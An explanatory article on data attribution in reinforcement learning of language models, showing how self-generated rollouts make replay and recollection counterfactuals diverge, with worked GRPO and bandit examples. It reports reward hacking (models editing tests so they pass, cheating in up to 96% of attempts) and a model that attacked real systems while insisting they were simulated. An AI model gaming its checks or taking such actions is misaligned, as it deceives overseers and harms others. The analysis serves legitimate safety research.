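# Why self-generated rollouts break counterfactual data attribution in reinforcement learning

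## How reinforcement learning on environments works, and what data attribution measures

Data attribution traces a trained model's behavior back to its training data. The basic question is counterfactual, namely how the model would behave if some of that data had been missing from training. Researchers built the standard methods for supervised learning, where people assemble the examples before training starts. Developers of language models now also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The model therefore learns from answers it wrote itself. If one source of tasks had been missing, the model would have written different answers afterwards, so there is more than one reasonable way to define what that source caused.

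### Environments and rollouts

An environment is a set of training tasks together with the program or model that scores the answers. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, give several examples. In one, the model has to fix a bug that makes a code repository's tests fail, and those tests score the fix. In another, the model must build a table of revenue by region in a copy of a spreadsheet program, and the grader compares the table with a reference solution. Some people in the industry call a single container with one task an environment, while others use the word for a collection of many tasks.

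A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, including any tool use before the final answer. Its reward is the score it receives, often 1 for success and 0 for failure. Barber and Denain's interviewees worried most about reward hacking, where a model collects the reward without doing the task, for instance by looking up the fix in a later version of the repository. Faulty scoring like this is one way an environment can train a habit that nobody intended.

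Training is on-policy when the current model generates the rollouts, instead of a fixed dataset supplying them (a "policy" is the model seen as a rule for choosing outputs). *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with supervised fine-tuning, where each prompt comes with one reference answer and every pass over the data raises the probability of that answer. In reinforcement learning, only the prompts are given, and training reinforces whichever of the model's own answers succeed.

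An experiment in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) shows how much the source of the answers matters. The researchers trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on its own correct answers in two ways. The first used only answers generated by the model as it was before this training, while the second used answers generated by the current model as training went on. The two versions did about equally well at first, but the second later did clearly better. The paper's explanation is that the current model starts as a near copy of the original and writes similar answers, but its answers differ more and more as training continues.

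### One round of GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* also introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call the workhorse of current training on automatically checkable reasoning tasks. A round begins when the trainer draws a task and has the current model attempt it $G$ times. Group sizes of 8 or 16 are common; *DeepSeekMath* used 64. The scorer assigns rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and each attempt then receives an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

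$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Finally, the optimizer adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts with a positive advantage more probable and attempts with a negative advantage less probable. A cap limits how much one update can gain by shifting an answer's probability, and a penalty applies when the model moves away from a reference model. The next round starts from the adjusted model.

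If two of eight attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If seven of the eight were correct, each correct attempt would get only +0.38. The same answer to the same task can therefore get a large or small advantage, depending on the other attempts in its group.

For right-or-wrong rewards, Bay and Yearick prove an exact formula for the update that one group produces, leaving the two safeguards aside. If $k$ of the $G$ attempts are correct, the update is

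$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

where $\bar{s}_+$ is the average direction in parameter space that makes the correct attempts more probable, and $\bar{s}_-$ is the same for the wrong ones. The bracket fixes which way the model moves. The factor $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the group's rewards, scales the move; it is largest when half the attempts succeed.

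When all attempts in a group succeed or all fail, $\sigma$ is zero and the advantage formula divides zero by zero. Standard implementations then set every advantage in the group to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes, so the model learns nothing from the group. Such groups are common. If the model solves a task with probability $p$, all $G$ attempts have the same outcome with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$, which is about 66% for groups of eight on a task solved 5% of the time. Bay and Yearick took measured solve rates for 215,608 problems in the mathematics dataset Big-Math and found that in 44% of groups of eight, all attempts would have the same outcome. Loss curves and accuracy figures look stable while this happens, according to *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), so ordinary monitoring does not reveal it. The number of rollouts an environment contributed is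 therefore a poor guide to how much the model learned there. And since $p$ depends on the model as well as the task, an environment may be useless early in training and instructive later, or the reverse.

### Measuring the effect of a training example

The plainest measure of what a piece of data did is the leave-one-out effect. Write $\theta$ for the parameters of the model trained on the whole dataset, $\theta_{-z}$ for the parameters after training again without the example $z$, and $B$ for a number that measures the behavior of interest, such as the probability of a certain answer. Then

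$$\mathrm{LOO}(z) = B(\theta_{-z}) - B(\theta)$$

A negative value means the behavior weakens when $z$ is removed, so $z$ was supporting it. Measuring this value requires a full training run for every example.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, took a shortcut from robust statistics and applied it to modern machine learning. Instead of deleting $z$, give it a little extra weight $\varepsilon$ in the training loss, and ask how fast the behavior changes as that weight grows from zero. The answer is a derivative, the influence function:

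$$\mathcal{I}(z) = \left.\frac{dB(\theta_\varepsilon)}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0} = -\nabla B(\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\theta)$$

Here $L(z,\theta)$ is the loss on $z$, and its gradient determines the direction in which training on $z$ moves the parameters. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, and its inverse accounts for how strongly the data as a whole constrain the parameters. The gradient of $B$ converts the resulting shift in parameters into a change in behavior. Each of the $n$ examples starts with weight $1/n$, so deleting one corresponds to $\varepsilon = -1/n$, and the leave-one-out effect is roughly $-\mathcal{I}(z)/n$. Koh and Liang tested this on a simple classifier of handwritten digits. For the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence, the predicted changes closely matched those from actual retraining. The derivation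 assumes that training has reached the single lowest point of a smooth, bowl-shaped loss. Large neural networks don't have such a loss, but Koh and Liang argue that the scores remain informative for them.

TracIn, from Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, dispenses with that assumption and follows the training run itself. Whenever the optimizer takes a step on $z$, the loss on some test example $z'$ goes up or down a little, and TracIn adds up these changes. For a small step the change is close to the step size times the product of two gradients, which is positive when a step that helps on $z$ also helps on $z'$. In practice one evaluates the gradients only at $k$ saved checkpoints $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k$ of the run, with step sizes $\eta_i$:

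$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z,z') = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \nabla L(z,\theta_i)\cdot \nabla L(z',\theta_i)$$

TracIn takes less computation than leave-one-out, but it measures something different. In its idealized form, the scores of all training examples sum exactly to the fall in test loss between the start and the end of training. If a dataset contains two copies of an example, deleting one is likely to change nothing, so each copy has a leave-one-out effect near zero, while TracIn gives credit to both. Pruthi and colleagues regard this as a point in TracIn's favor. They are probably right when the goal is to explain how the model came to be as it is, but zero is the correct answer for someone deciding whether to delete one copy.

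In statistics, an estimand is the quantity a method is meant to measure, and an estimator is the procedure that approximates it. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that defining an estimand for data attribution requires choosing the behavior, the intervention on the data, and the training process that turns the intervention into a counterfactual model. To separate the effect of these choices from approximation error, they used a small classifier of clothing images, for which they could calculate reference answers accurately. Different estimands still ranked the training examples differently. Scores for the effect of a single training step were nearly uncorrelated with scores for the effect of re-optimizing the model after slightly changing an example's weight. Better approximations would not resolve such disagreements. Li and colleagues also found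 that, with the estimand held fixed, the approximations got worse as the change to the data or the parameters grew.

### The premise that the other data stay the same

A small supervised problem shows the estimand and what it assumes. Suppose a model has one parameter, $w$, which is its prediction of how many days a parcel will take, and the training data are three past deliveries that took 1, 2 and 6 days. With half the squared error as the loss, the best prediction is the mean, 3. Without the six-day record it is 1.5, so the leave-one-out effect of that record on the prediction is −1.5. The influence function estimates this effect as −1. The estimator is off by 0.5 because it uses a derivative, which describes a tiny change in a record's weight, and removing one of three records is a large change.

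The same model can also learn step by step. It starts at $w = 0$, visits the three records in order, and moves a tenth of the way toward each. The prediction goes from 0 to 0.1, then to 0.29, then to 0.861. Without the first record, it goes from 0 to 0.2 and then to 0.78. Removing the first record changes the later steps (the second record now moves the prediction by 0.20 instead of 0.19), so the leave-one-out effect, −0.081, is slightly smaller in size than the 0.1 that the first step contributed. But the later records are still 2 and 6, because the parcels arrived before training began and $w$ could not affect when they arrived.

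All of the methods above assume that perturbing one training point does not change the future training data, a premise Rege (2026) identifies in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*. Leave-one-out retraining uses the remaining examples exactly as they were, the influence function keeps their losses unchanged in the sum, and TracIn takes the run's data as given at every checkpoint. The premise holds if the process that supplies the data does not depend on the learner's state, as with the parcels.

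On-policy training does not meet that condition. In GRPO, the second "record" would be an answer the model wrote after learning from the first. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about reinforcement learning in general, where each piece of experience both updates the model and shapes the experience it collects next. The paper notes that one can still compute a TracIn score for a rollout, but the score leaves out the rollout's effect on later experience, and the resulting error may compound from round to round.

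### Which environment to repair

Developers want data attribution when a model does something it should not. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins increasingly often. Responses in an optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Staff compared reinforcement learning rollouts from the same tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the rollouts with those words higher. They removed that reward signal. The comparison is good evidence that the reward favored the habit. It is harder to say how often the final model would have mentioned goblins without that reward, because the habit also grew in answers without the Nerdy prompt and because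 rollouts can end up as training data for later models.

In a more serious case, Anthropic looked in 2026 for the origin of what it calls biased reasoning in its model Claude Mythos 5, which had attacked real computer systems during a security test while insisting, against considerable evidence, that they were simulated. The company did not find a single root cause. Such reasoning occurred in training rollouts but did not become more frequent as training went on, which Anthropic takes as a sign that its environments do not directly reward it. That inference is reasonable for the mixture of environments as a whole but weaker for any one of them, since the overall rate could stay flat if one environment increased the behavior while others reduced it.

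A developer in this position would like to know the leave-one-out effect of every environment in the mixture, $B(\theta_{-e}) - B(\theta)$, where an environment $e$ takes the place of the example $z$. The natural environment to repair first is the one whose absence would weaken the behavior most. Calculating this effect exactly requires a model trained on everything except $e$, but in on-policy training most of that data is text the model has not yet generated.

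## How removing one environment changes all the later training data

If a developer deletes an environment from the mixture and trains again from the same starting point, the new run can match the old one exactly until the first batch that contained one of the deleted environment's tasks. From then on the parameters differ, which can change the answers the model writes, the tasks the training program selects, and how strongly an answer changes the model.

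### Different rollouts

A language model writes by sampling one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from probabilities that its parameters determine. A small change in the parameters shifts those probabilities slightly, and once one sampled token differs, the model continues the answer from different text. After a few rounds of training without the deleted environment, nearly all the rollouts may differ from those in the log. Much of this divergence is noise. If the model still solves a task 40% of the time and by the same methods, the new rollouts are a fresh sample of the same kind of data, and training on them should have about the same result. The removal matters when it changes how often the model produces some kind of answer that training rewards or penalizes.

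Rare behaviors are especially sensitive to removing an environment. For example, suppose environment A contains coding tasks whose tests the model can edit, so a rollout can earn the reward by making the tests pass trivially. Environment B has the same flaw, but its tasks are so hard that the model never solves them honestly, so a rollout in B gets a reward of 1 if it uses this shortcut and 0 otherwise. Let $p$ be the probability that a rollout in B uses the shortcut. Without A in the training mixture, $p$ is 0.001. Training on A makes test editing more likely in general and raises $p$ to 0.05.

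Since GRPO ignores groups with uniform rewards, B can teach the shortcut only through mixed ones. For groups of eight, the chance of a mixed group is

$$P_{\text{mixed}} = 1 - (1-p)^8 - p^8$$

*Knapsack RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives this formula for groups of any size. The result is about 0.8% for $p = 0.001$ and about 34% for $p = 0.05$. Over 1,000 groups, or 8,000 rollouts, the run without A would produce about 8 shortcuts in B and about 8 groups from which the model can learn the shortcut. The run with A produces about 400 shortcuts and about 337 such groups. Nearly all the shortcuts in B's log would be absent without A, although B's tasks and scorer are the same in both runs.

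These figures assume a constant $p$, but $p$ would change during training. Each mixed group makes the shortcut more likely, so later groups are mixed more often, up to 99% of them when $p$ reaches 0.5. Beyond that point the share falls, because more groups consist entirely of shortcuts. In the run without A, the 8 mixed groups also reinforce the shortcut, so the habit might still develop later with enough training on B.

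Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, ran a similar experiment with supervised fine-tuning in place of A. Their environment asks the model to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model receives a solution file and a test file and can tamper with either. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the 15,599 solutions used for fine-tuning and cheated in about 1.2% of them. The fine-tuned models still almost never cheated when reinforcement learning began. Several then learned to exploit the tests within 100 training steps, and one, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheated in 96% of attempts in the final evaluation. When the researchers skipped the fine-tuning, six of the eight models they trained, including that one, never learned to cheat.

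That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cheating examples, since fine-tuning also changed the models in other ways. Khalifa and colleagues came closer to isolating it by keeping the fine-tuning set at 2,000 examples and varying only the share that cheated, from 5% to 20%. All three models in this test began cheating earlier with the higher shares than with 5%. But reinforcement learning doesn't always amplify the effect of cheating examples. Llama3.1-8B was fine-tuned on the original data, in which 1.2% of examples cheated, and its cheating rate stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning.

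### Different tasks

Many training programs choose tasks according to how the current model performs. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used variant of GRPO, uses a filter called dynamic sampling. The trainer draws tasks, has the model attempt each one several times, and discards every task whose attempts all succeeded or all failed, until the batch is full. When DAPO's techniques were added to GRPO one after another, dynamic sampling brought the largest gain, from 42% to 50% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. The filter can discard so many tasks that *Confucius3-Math* (2025) reports generating up to three to nine times more samples for each batch. As *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out, the filter also biases training toward problems of medium difficulty, and which problems those are depends on the model.

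Measurements by Li, Chen and colleagues show how far the pool can shift within one run. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, in groups of eight attempts, without such a filter. Early on, every attempt failed in up to 95% of groups. After 600 iterations, groups in which every attempt succeeded had become common, and their share eventually reached 40%. The share of rollouts that contributed to an update never exceeded 60%, and by iteration 1,000 it had dropped to about 20%.

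Because the batch has a fixed size, when more groups from one environment pass the filter, fewer places are left for the others. Suppose the example also includes an environment C, whose tasks offer no shortcut and where 60% of groups have mixed rewards, with or without A. The trainer draws from B and C equally often. Without A, B fills about 1% of the batch after filtering, since so few of its groups survive. With A, B fills about 36%, and C's share drops from 99% to 64%. Removing A therefore changes how much the model trains on C, even though A has no effect on how the model answers C's tasks. The places that A's own tasks filled also go to other environments.

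Adaptive curricula make the dependence explicit. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning*, divide the training problems into categories, such as subjects or levels of difficulty, and keep a running score $Q(c)$ for each category $c$, starting at zero. After every batch, the trainer averages the absolute values of the advantages over the category's rollouts. Calling this average $r_t(c)$, it updates the score by

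$$Q_{t+1}(c) = \alpha\, r_t(c) + (1-\alpha)\, Q_t(c)$$

where $\alpha$ sets how quickly old results fade. To choose the next problem, the trainer draws a category with probability

$$P(c) = \frac{e^{Q_t(c)/\tau}}{\sum_{c'} e^{Q_t(c')/\tau}}$$

and then picks a problem from it at random. A high temperature $\tau$ makes the choice nearly uniform, while a low one concentrates it on the top-scoring categories. The absolute advantage stands in for learning progress, because the size of an update is roughly proportional to it. For right-or-wrong rewards and a success rate $p$, Chen and colleagues derive an expected value of $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which peaks at $p = 0.5$. The rule therefore favors categories that the current model solves about half the time.

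The sampling rule would also favor B once the shortcut appeared, because advantages don't show how a rollout earned its reward. The derived formula gives B an average absolute advantage of 0.06 without A and 0.44 with A. These values are too high for small groups because the formula treats each group's mean and standard deviation as equal to their long-run values. In groups of eight, the averages are about 0.005 without A and 0.23 with it. If B's score settles at these values, and we assume for illustration a temperature of 0.2 and one other category with a steady score of 0.6, the rule would draw about 5% of problems from B without A and 14% with it.

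Some curricula change the problems themselves. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) introduced 400 environments that generate their own problems, such as arrays to sort. Each environment starts at its lowest difficulty and adds a harder level, such as longer arrays, whenever the model solves at least 90% of the problems at the current top level. In a test with 256 environments, the top levels ranged from 0 to 12 after 400 training steps. If practice in one environment helps the model advance in another, the second environment's log will contain problems that it would not have generated without the first. A shortcut that gets wrong answers accepted would have the same effect, because the rule counts accepted answers.

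If a training program goes through a fixed list of tasks in a fixed order, removing an environment changes the list only by deleting that environment's tasks. But the rollouts on the remaining tasks still come from the current model, so the rollouts and their rewards and advantages can change.

### Different credit for the same answer

Removing an environment can change how strongly an answer affects training, even when the model writes exactly the same answer to the same task. In GRPO, this happens because an answer's advantage depends on the rewards of the other attempts in its group. If only one of eight attempts in B uses a shortcut, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, but if four use it, each gets only +1. *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, on average over groups with mixed rewards, the update on a task is the ideal reinforcement learning gradient multiplied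 by a factor that depends on the current success rate.

Dynamic sampling appears to add another distortion. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (Gan, Li et al., 2026) proves that the filter multiplies the average advantage of correct answers by $1/(1-p^{G-1})$ and that of incorrect answers by $1/(1-(1-p)^{G-1})$. With a group size $G$ of 8 and a success rate $p$ of 0.1, the factors are 1.00 and 1.92. The paper concludes that on hard tasks the model learns to avoid the failures it has seen and makes too little use of the rare successes.

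Here, A mainly changes how many of B's failures take part in training, and has much less effect on the weight of each one. The factors are easy to misread for attribution because the factor for B's failures would be about 143 without A and 3.3 with it. A failure that survives the filter has an average advantage of about −0.4 in both cases, and the advantages within each surviving group still sum to zero. The factors are large because the unfiltered average includes many failures with an advantage of zero, which the filter discards.

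Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older algorithm from which GRPO derives, uses a critic to estimate advantages. The critic is a second network that predicts the eventual reward from a partly finished answer. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) contrasts it with a reward model, which usually stays fixed during training. The critic estimates the reward the current model can expect, so it must keep learning as the model changes. Without A, it would train on different rollouts and make different errors. Such errors can harm learning. In a small grid-navigation game, Hu and colleagues found that the most harmful records tended to have badly wrong advantage estimates, often with the wrong sign, so that poor moves were credited and good ones blamed.

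Removing A could change the score of an unchanged answer if the reward depends on the model being trained. A program that runs a fixed set of tests on an answer gives it the same reward whether or not A was in the mixture. A reward model that developers retrain during the run on the current model's answers may not, because removing A could change the answers it trains on. Retraining a reward model this way can improve it. In *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), an evaluator trained on the current model's answers improved more than one that kept training on the original model's answers, and the latter evaluator could even get worse.

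### Testing the case against frozen data

Once an environment is used in training, it helps shape the model, and the data collected afterward depend on that model. Removing the environment would therefore change the later data, which also shape the final model. A method that freezes the later data as logged leaves out this part of the effect of removal.

The first premise is generally accepted, but the strength of the dependence varies. Chen and colleagues trained models on the same pool of number puzzles in random order and in order of difficulty. A 3-billion-parameter model solved 86% of test puzzles after the random order and only 55% after the easy-to-hard one. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics problems scored almost the same with both orders, 77% and 76% on one benchmark. Different training data can also lead to the same final behavior. When Khalifa and colleagues varied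 the share of cheating examples, Llama-3.2-3B ended up cheating in about 80% of attempts with every share, and only the speed changed. If a behavior appears regardless of the later data, freezing those data does little harm to an estimate of the behavior's final strength.

On-policy training makes the second premise true by definition, but later data may depend very little on a particular environment. An environment used only in the last round has no later data to influence. If every rollout in a group gets the same reward, and this holds for all of an environment's groups, the environment produces no GRPO update, so removing it affects later rollouts at most indirectly, by changing the composition of batches. Removing an environment full of tasks the model could already solve should also change later data very little, although the environment may matter more once others are gone. Liu and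 colleagues, who test whether a given prompt was part of a model's reinforcement learning, found the evidence weakest for prompts on which the model had succeeded consistently before that training.

Small updates also weaken the dependence. Rege proves, for a learner that repeatedly chooses between two options, that the error from freezing later data shrinks with the square of the learning rate. The effect being estimated generally shrinks only in proportion to the learning rate, so with small enough steps the error becomes small compared with the effect. But the proof requires the probability of each option to stay away from 0 and 1. The shortcut in B starts with a probability of one in a thousand, the kind of case this condition excludes.

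Even if both dependences are strong, the removed environment must also change the later data in a way that matters for the behavior under investigation. If A only made the model's answers in B longer, freezing B's log might be harmless for a question about test editing. In the example, A makes shortcuts more frequent, and those shortcuts teach the behavior.

In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) provide the best experimental evidence that freezing can be harmless. They estimated the influence of training samples on simulated walking robots in two ways, one that accounts for changes in later rollouts and one that ignores them. They then retrained without various subsets of the data, letting the changed model collect new rollouts, and checked how well each set of estimates predicted the results. For one robot, the rank correlation was 0.192 when the estimates accounted for the changes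 and 0.191 when they ignored them. For the other, both were 0.218.

This is a fair test because the retraining included new rollouts, and it suggests that the simpler method loses almost nothing for individual samples over a short stretch of training. It is much weaker evidence about deleting an environment, because the experiment covered two consecutive rounds of PPO, which left little time for the later data to change. The difference between 8 and 337 teaching groups in B can keep growing as long as training continues. Correlations near 0.2 also mean that both sets of scores missed most of the variation in the measured effects. Liu, Tang and colleagues caution that the result may not hold universally, and they leave open when changes in later data become dominant.

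In the A and B example, freezing would mislead a developer about A. A method that deletes A's rollouts but keeps B's log would still train the model on 337 groups that reward test editing. The model would probably learn to edit tests from them, so A would appear to have contributed little. In an actual run without A, B would supply about 8 such groups over the same stretch of training.

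## Replaying the log or collecting it again: two different counterfactuals

A developer who asks what one piece of training data caused can either keep all later data as logged or let the changed model generate its later data again. Rege calls these counterfactuals replay and recollection, respectively. In the example of environments A and B, only recollection removes the rewarded shortcuts that the model took in B because it had trained on A. Rege's paper defines the data's effect under each counterfactual exactly, derives a formula for the difference between the two effects, and constructs a small case in which they have opposite signs.

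### The same problem in online advertising

An earlier version of the distinction comes from advertising. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) studied the system that places ads next to Bing's search results. A statistical model predicts how likely users are to click on each ad, and an auction combines these predictions with the advertisers' bids to choose which ads appear. Engineers considering a new model want to know, without running a new experiment, how it would have performed over some past period.

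For some systems, stored data answer such a question directly. To test a new image classifier, one can run it on stored labeled images and count the errors. This works because the images and labels don't depend on the classifier, and the tester knows both the classifier and the scoring rule. According to Bottou and colleagues, replaying stored data generally requires knowing every dependency on every causal path between the change and the measured result. The ad system doesn't meet this condition because a new model may show different ads, and the log doesn't contain the clicks those ads would have received. The ads people see today also have slower effects on whether they come back, how much advertisers bid, and what data the next version of the model learns from.

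Bottou and colleagues often cut the slow paths on purpose. They ask how the system would have performed with other settings "without incurring user or advertiser reactions". That could never have happened, but they regard it as a legitimate counterfactual as long as people state the assumption and keep checking it. They recommend checking more than revenue, for example human ratings of the ads' relevance, because an operator can raise revenue at the expense of users and advertisers. For a small change that advertisers do react to, Bottou and colleagues calculate the total effect as the direct effect of the change plus the effect of the resulting changes in bids. Rege's formula has the same two parts, with later training data in place of the bids.

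### Replay

Rege describes training as a sequence of rounds, numbered from 1 to $T$. At the start of round $t$ the learner has a state $\theta_t$, which for a language model means its parameters and anything else the training program carries forward. An interaction $z_t$ then takes place. In GRPO this could be a task together with a group of rollouts and their rewards. The probability of each possible interaction depends on the learner's state and on the history so far. After the interaction the learner updates its state by some rule $U_t$:

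$$\theta_{t+1} = U_t(\theta_t, z_t, w_t)$$

The weight $w_t$ scales how much the model learns from the interaction in round $t$, and in a normal run every weight is 1. To study round $t$, we set $w_t = 1 + \varepsilon$ and keep the other weights at 1. With $\varepsilon = -1$ the weight is zero, so the model wrote the rollouts but learned nothing from them. This is a milder change than deleting an environment, because the rollouts still happened and took up their places in the batch.

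The unit is an occurrence, a single use of a rollout at a particular point in training. In the formulas, an occurrence is everything the learner used in round $t$. A model can write the same answer to the same task early and late in a run. Rege treats these two occurrences as separate causes because they update different versions of the model and lead to different later data.

For replay, take the complete log $z_{1:T}$ and run the updates again with the changed weight, giving the learner exactly the interactions in the log. Write $B_\varepsilon(z_{1:T})$ for the behavior of the final model that results. The replay effect is $B_\varepsilon(z_{1:T}) - B_0(z_{1:T})$, and the replay influence is the corresponding rate of change for a very small change in weight:

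$$I^{\text{rep}}(z_{1:T}) = \left.\frac{d}{d\varepsilon} B_\varepsilon(z_{1:T})\right|_{\varepsilon=0}$$

A positive influence means that giving the occurrence more weight strengthens the behavior. Removing the occurrence lowers its weight, so a positive influence predicts that removal weakens the behavior.

Replay is the right counterfactual for anyone who will train again on stored data. RINSE, a filtering method built by Liu, Tang and colleagues, does this. It trains normally for up to five rounds, scores the rollout data from those rounds, discards the samples that appear most harmful, and repeats the updates from the same starting point on the remaining samples, without generating new rollouts. Replay does not describe what will happen if a developer fixes an environment and then starts a new training run, because the new model will generate its own rollouts.

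Papers use these terms differently. Liu, Tang and colleagues define their leave-one-out effect by "replaying" the rest of training, but they let future rollouts change with the model, which is recollection in Rege's terms.

### Recollection from a fixed past

To define recollection, Rege splits the log at the round under study. Let $h = z_{1:t}$ be the history up to and including that round, and let $c = z_{t+1:T}$ be one possible continuation. The history stays as it was. The continuation is open, and the changed learner generates it with probability $Q_\varepsilon(c \mid h)$. Averaging the final behavior over all continuations gives

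$$\Psi_\varepsilon(h) = \sum_c Q_\varepsilon(c \mid h)\, B_\varepsilon(h, c)$$

The effect of the change is $\Psi_\varepsilon(h) - \Psi_0(h)$. Rege calls the derivative of this effect at $\varepsilon = 0$ the conditional interventional influence, written $I^{\text{int}}(h)$ here. It is "interventional" because the change can affect what happens afterwards, and "conditional" because the history up to round $t$ is given.

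Fixing that history is consistent with changing a weight in round $t$. The learner updates only after that round's interaction, so the change can't affect that interaction or anything before it.

For the unchanged learner, too, $\Psi_0(h)$ is the expected behavior over all the ways the original run could have continued after round $t$. The logged run is one of those continuations, and if it was an unlikely one, its final model's behavior may be far from $\Psi_0(h)$.

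The history stops at round $t$ because stopping later or earlier would measure a different effect. Fixing the whole log would leave only one continuation, with probability 1, and reduce the sum to $B_\varepsilon(z_{1:T})$, which is replay. Stopping a few rounds after $t$ would be partial replay, since those rounds contain data that the changed learner might not have produced. If the history stopped before $t$, the interaction in round $t$ would also be random, and the result would be an average over everything that could have happened in that round, including rollouts that the model never generated. Rege calls this average a slot-level influence. It can be useful for judging a stage of training, but it doesn't measure the influence of the specific rollout in the log.

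### The difference between the two

A change in weight acts on $\Psi_\varepsilon(h)$ in two places, because both the probability of each continuation and the behavior it leads to depend on $\varepsilon$. The product rule of calculus gives one term for each:

$$I^{\text{int}}(h) = \sum_c Q_0(c \mid h)\, I^{\text{rep}}(h,c) \;+\; \sum_c \dot{Q}(c \mid h)\, B_0(h,c)$$

Here $\dot{Q}(c \mid h)$ is the rate at which the probability of continuation $c$ changes with $\varepsilon$. This equation is Rege's Theorem 1. The first sum is the average replay influence over the continuations of the original run. Replay omits the second sum, which corrects for the shift in later data.

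The correction has a more intuitive form. Probabilities always add up to 1, so when some continuations become more likely, others must become less likely by the same total amount, and the values of $\dot{Q}$ sum to zero. One can therefore subtract the same number from every $B_0(h,c)$ without changing the result. Rege subtracts the behavior of the model right after round $t$:

$$\sum_c \dot{Q}(c \mid h)\,\big[\,B_0(h,c) - B(\theta_{t+1})\,\big]$$

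Each bracket measures how much the rest of training along continuation $c$ would change the behavior. The correction is large when the occurrence makes some continuations more likely and those continuations move the behavior in a particular direction. If all continuations lead to the same behavior, the correction is zero no matter how much the data shift.

It is also zero when the later data do not depend on the learner. With a fixed dataset, $Q_\varepsilon(c \mid h)$ is the same for every $\varepsilon$, so $\dot{Q}$ is zero and only the average replay influence remains. If the order of the data is also fixed, as with the three parcel records, there is only one continuation, and replay and recollection are the same calculation. Rege proves that they also agree on average for changes of any size, including full removal. Researchers working on supervised learning therefore had no need to choose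 between them.

Theorem 1 compares recollection with an average of replay influences, but a developer usually has only one log. A replay score from that log can differ from the recollection influence because it omits the correction and because the logged continuation may be unusual.

### A two-round example with opposite signs

Rege's example is a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between slot machines, or "arms", without knowing their payout rates. This one has two arms and two rounds. Arm 1 always pays, and arm 0 pays 95% of the time. The learner's state is a single number $p$, the probability that it pulls arm 1, and the behavior of interest is $p$ after the second round.

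The update works on the log-odds of $p$, written $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. After a payout, the learner raises the probability of the arm it pulled:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p_{t+1}) = \operatorname{logit}(p_t) + \begin{cases} \;\;\,\eta_t w_t / p_t & \text{if arm 1 paid} \\ -\,\eta_t w_t / (1-p_t) & \text{if arm 0 paid} \end{cases}$$

If the arm gives no reward, $p$ stays the same. The step size is $\eta_t$. Dividing by the probability of the chosen arm gives more weight to rewards from rarely chosen arms, which compensates for how seldom the learner tries them.

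The learner starts with probability $p_1 = 1/4$ of pulling arm 1 and a step size of $(\ln 3)/4$. In the first round it pulls arm 1 and receives a reward. This raises the log-odds of arm 1 from $-\ln 3$ to 0, so $p_2 = 1/2$. The second step size is 2. How much did the first pull contribute to the final probability of arm 1?

Suppose the first pull gets a little extra weight, enough to make $p_2$ equal to 0.51. In replay the second round stays as logged. If the log has a payout from arm 1, the original learner's log-odds went from 0 to 4. The changed learner starts slightly ahead, at 0.04, but adds only $2/0.51 = 3.92$ and finishes at 3.96. If the log has a payout from arm 0, the original learner went from 0 to −4, while the changed learner drops by $2/0.49 = 4.08$ and finishes at −4.04. In both cases the extra weight slightly lowers the final probability of arm 1. A higher $p_2$ shrinks the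 update from an arm 1 payout and enlarges the update from an arm 0 payout, and with such a large step size this effect outweighs the head start. The head start survives only if arm 0 was pulled and did not pay.

When the log is collected again, the changed learner makes a new second pull and chooses arm 1 in 51% of cases instead of 50%. The second pull nearly determines the outcome, since the final probability of arm 1 is 0.982 if the learner pulls arm 1 and averages 0.042 if it pulls arm 0. The extra percentage point therefore adds about 0.0094 to the expected final probability, far more than the roughly 0.0004 that the replay part subtracts.

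The exact influences follow from the formula. Near $\varepsilon = 0$, $p_2$ changes at a rate of $(\ln 3)/4 \approx 0.275$ per unit of $\varepsilon$. With the second round held as logged, the final probability changes by −0.0707 per unit of $p_2$ after a payout from either arm, and by 1 if arm 0 did not pay. These outcomes have probabilities of 0.975 and 0.025, so the average replay influence is

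$$0.275 \times (0.975 \times -0.0707 + 0.025 \times 1) \approx -0.012$$

The correction for the second pull is

$$0.275 \times (0.982 - 0.042) \approx +0.258$$

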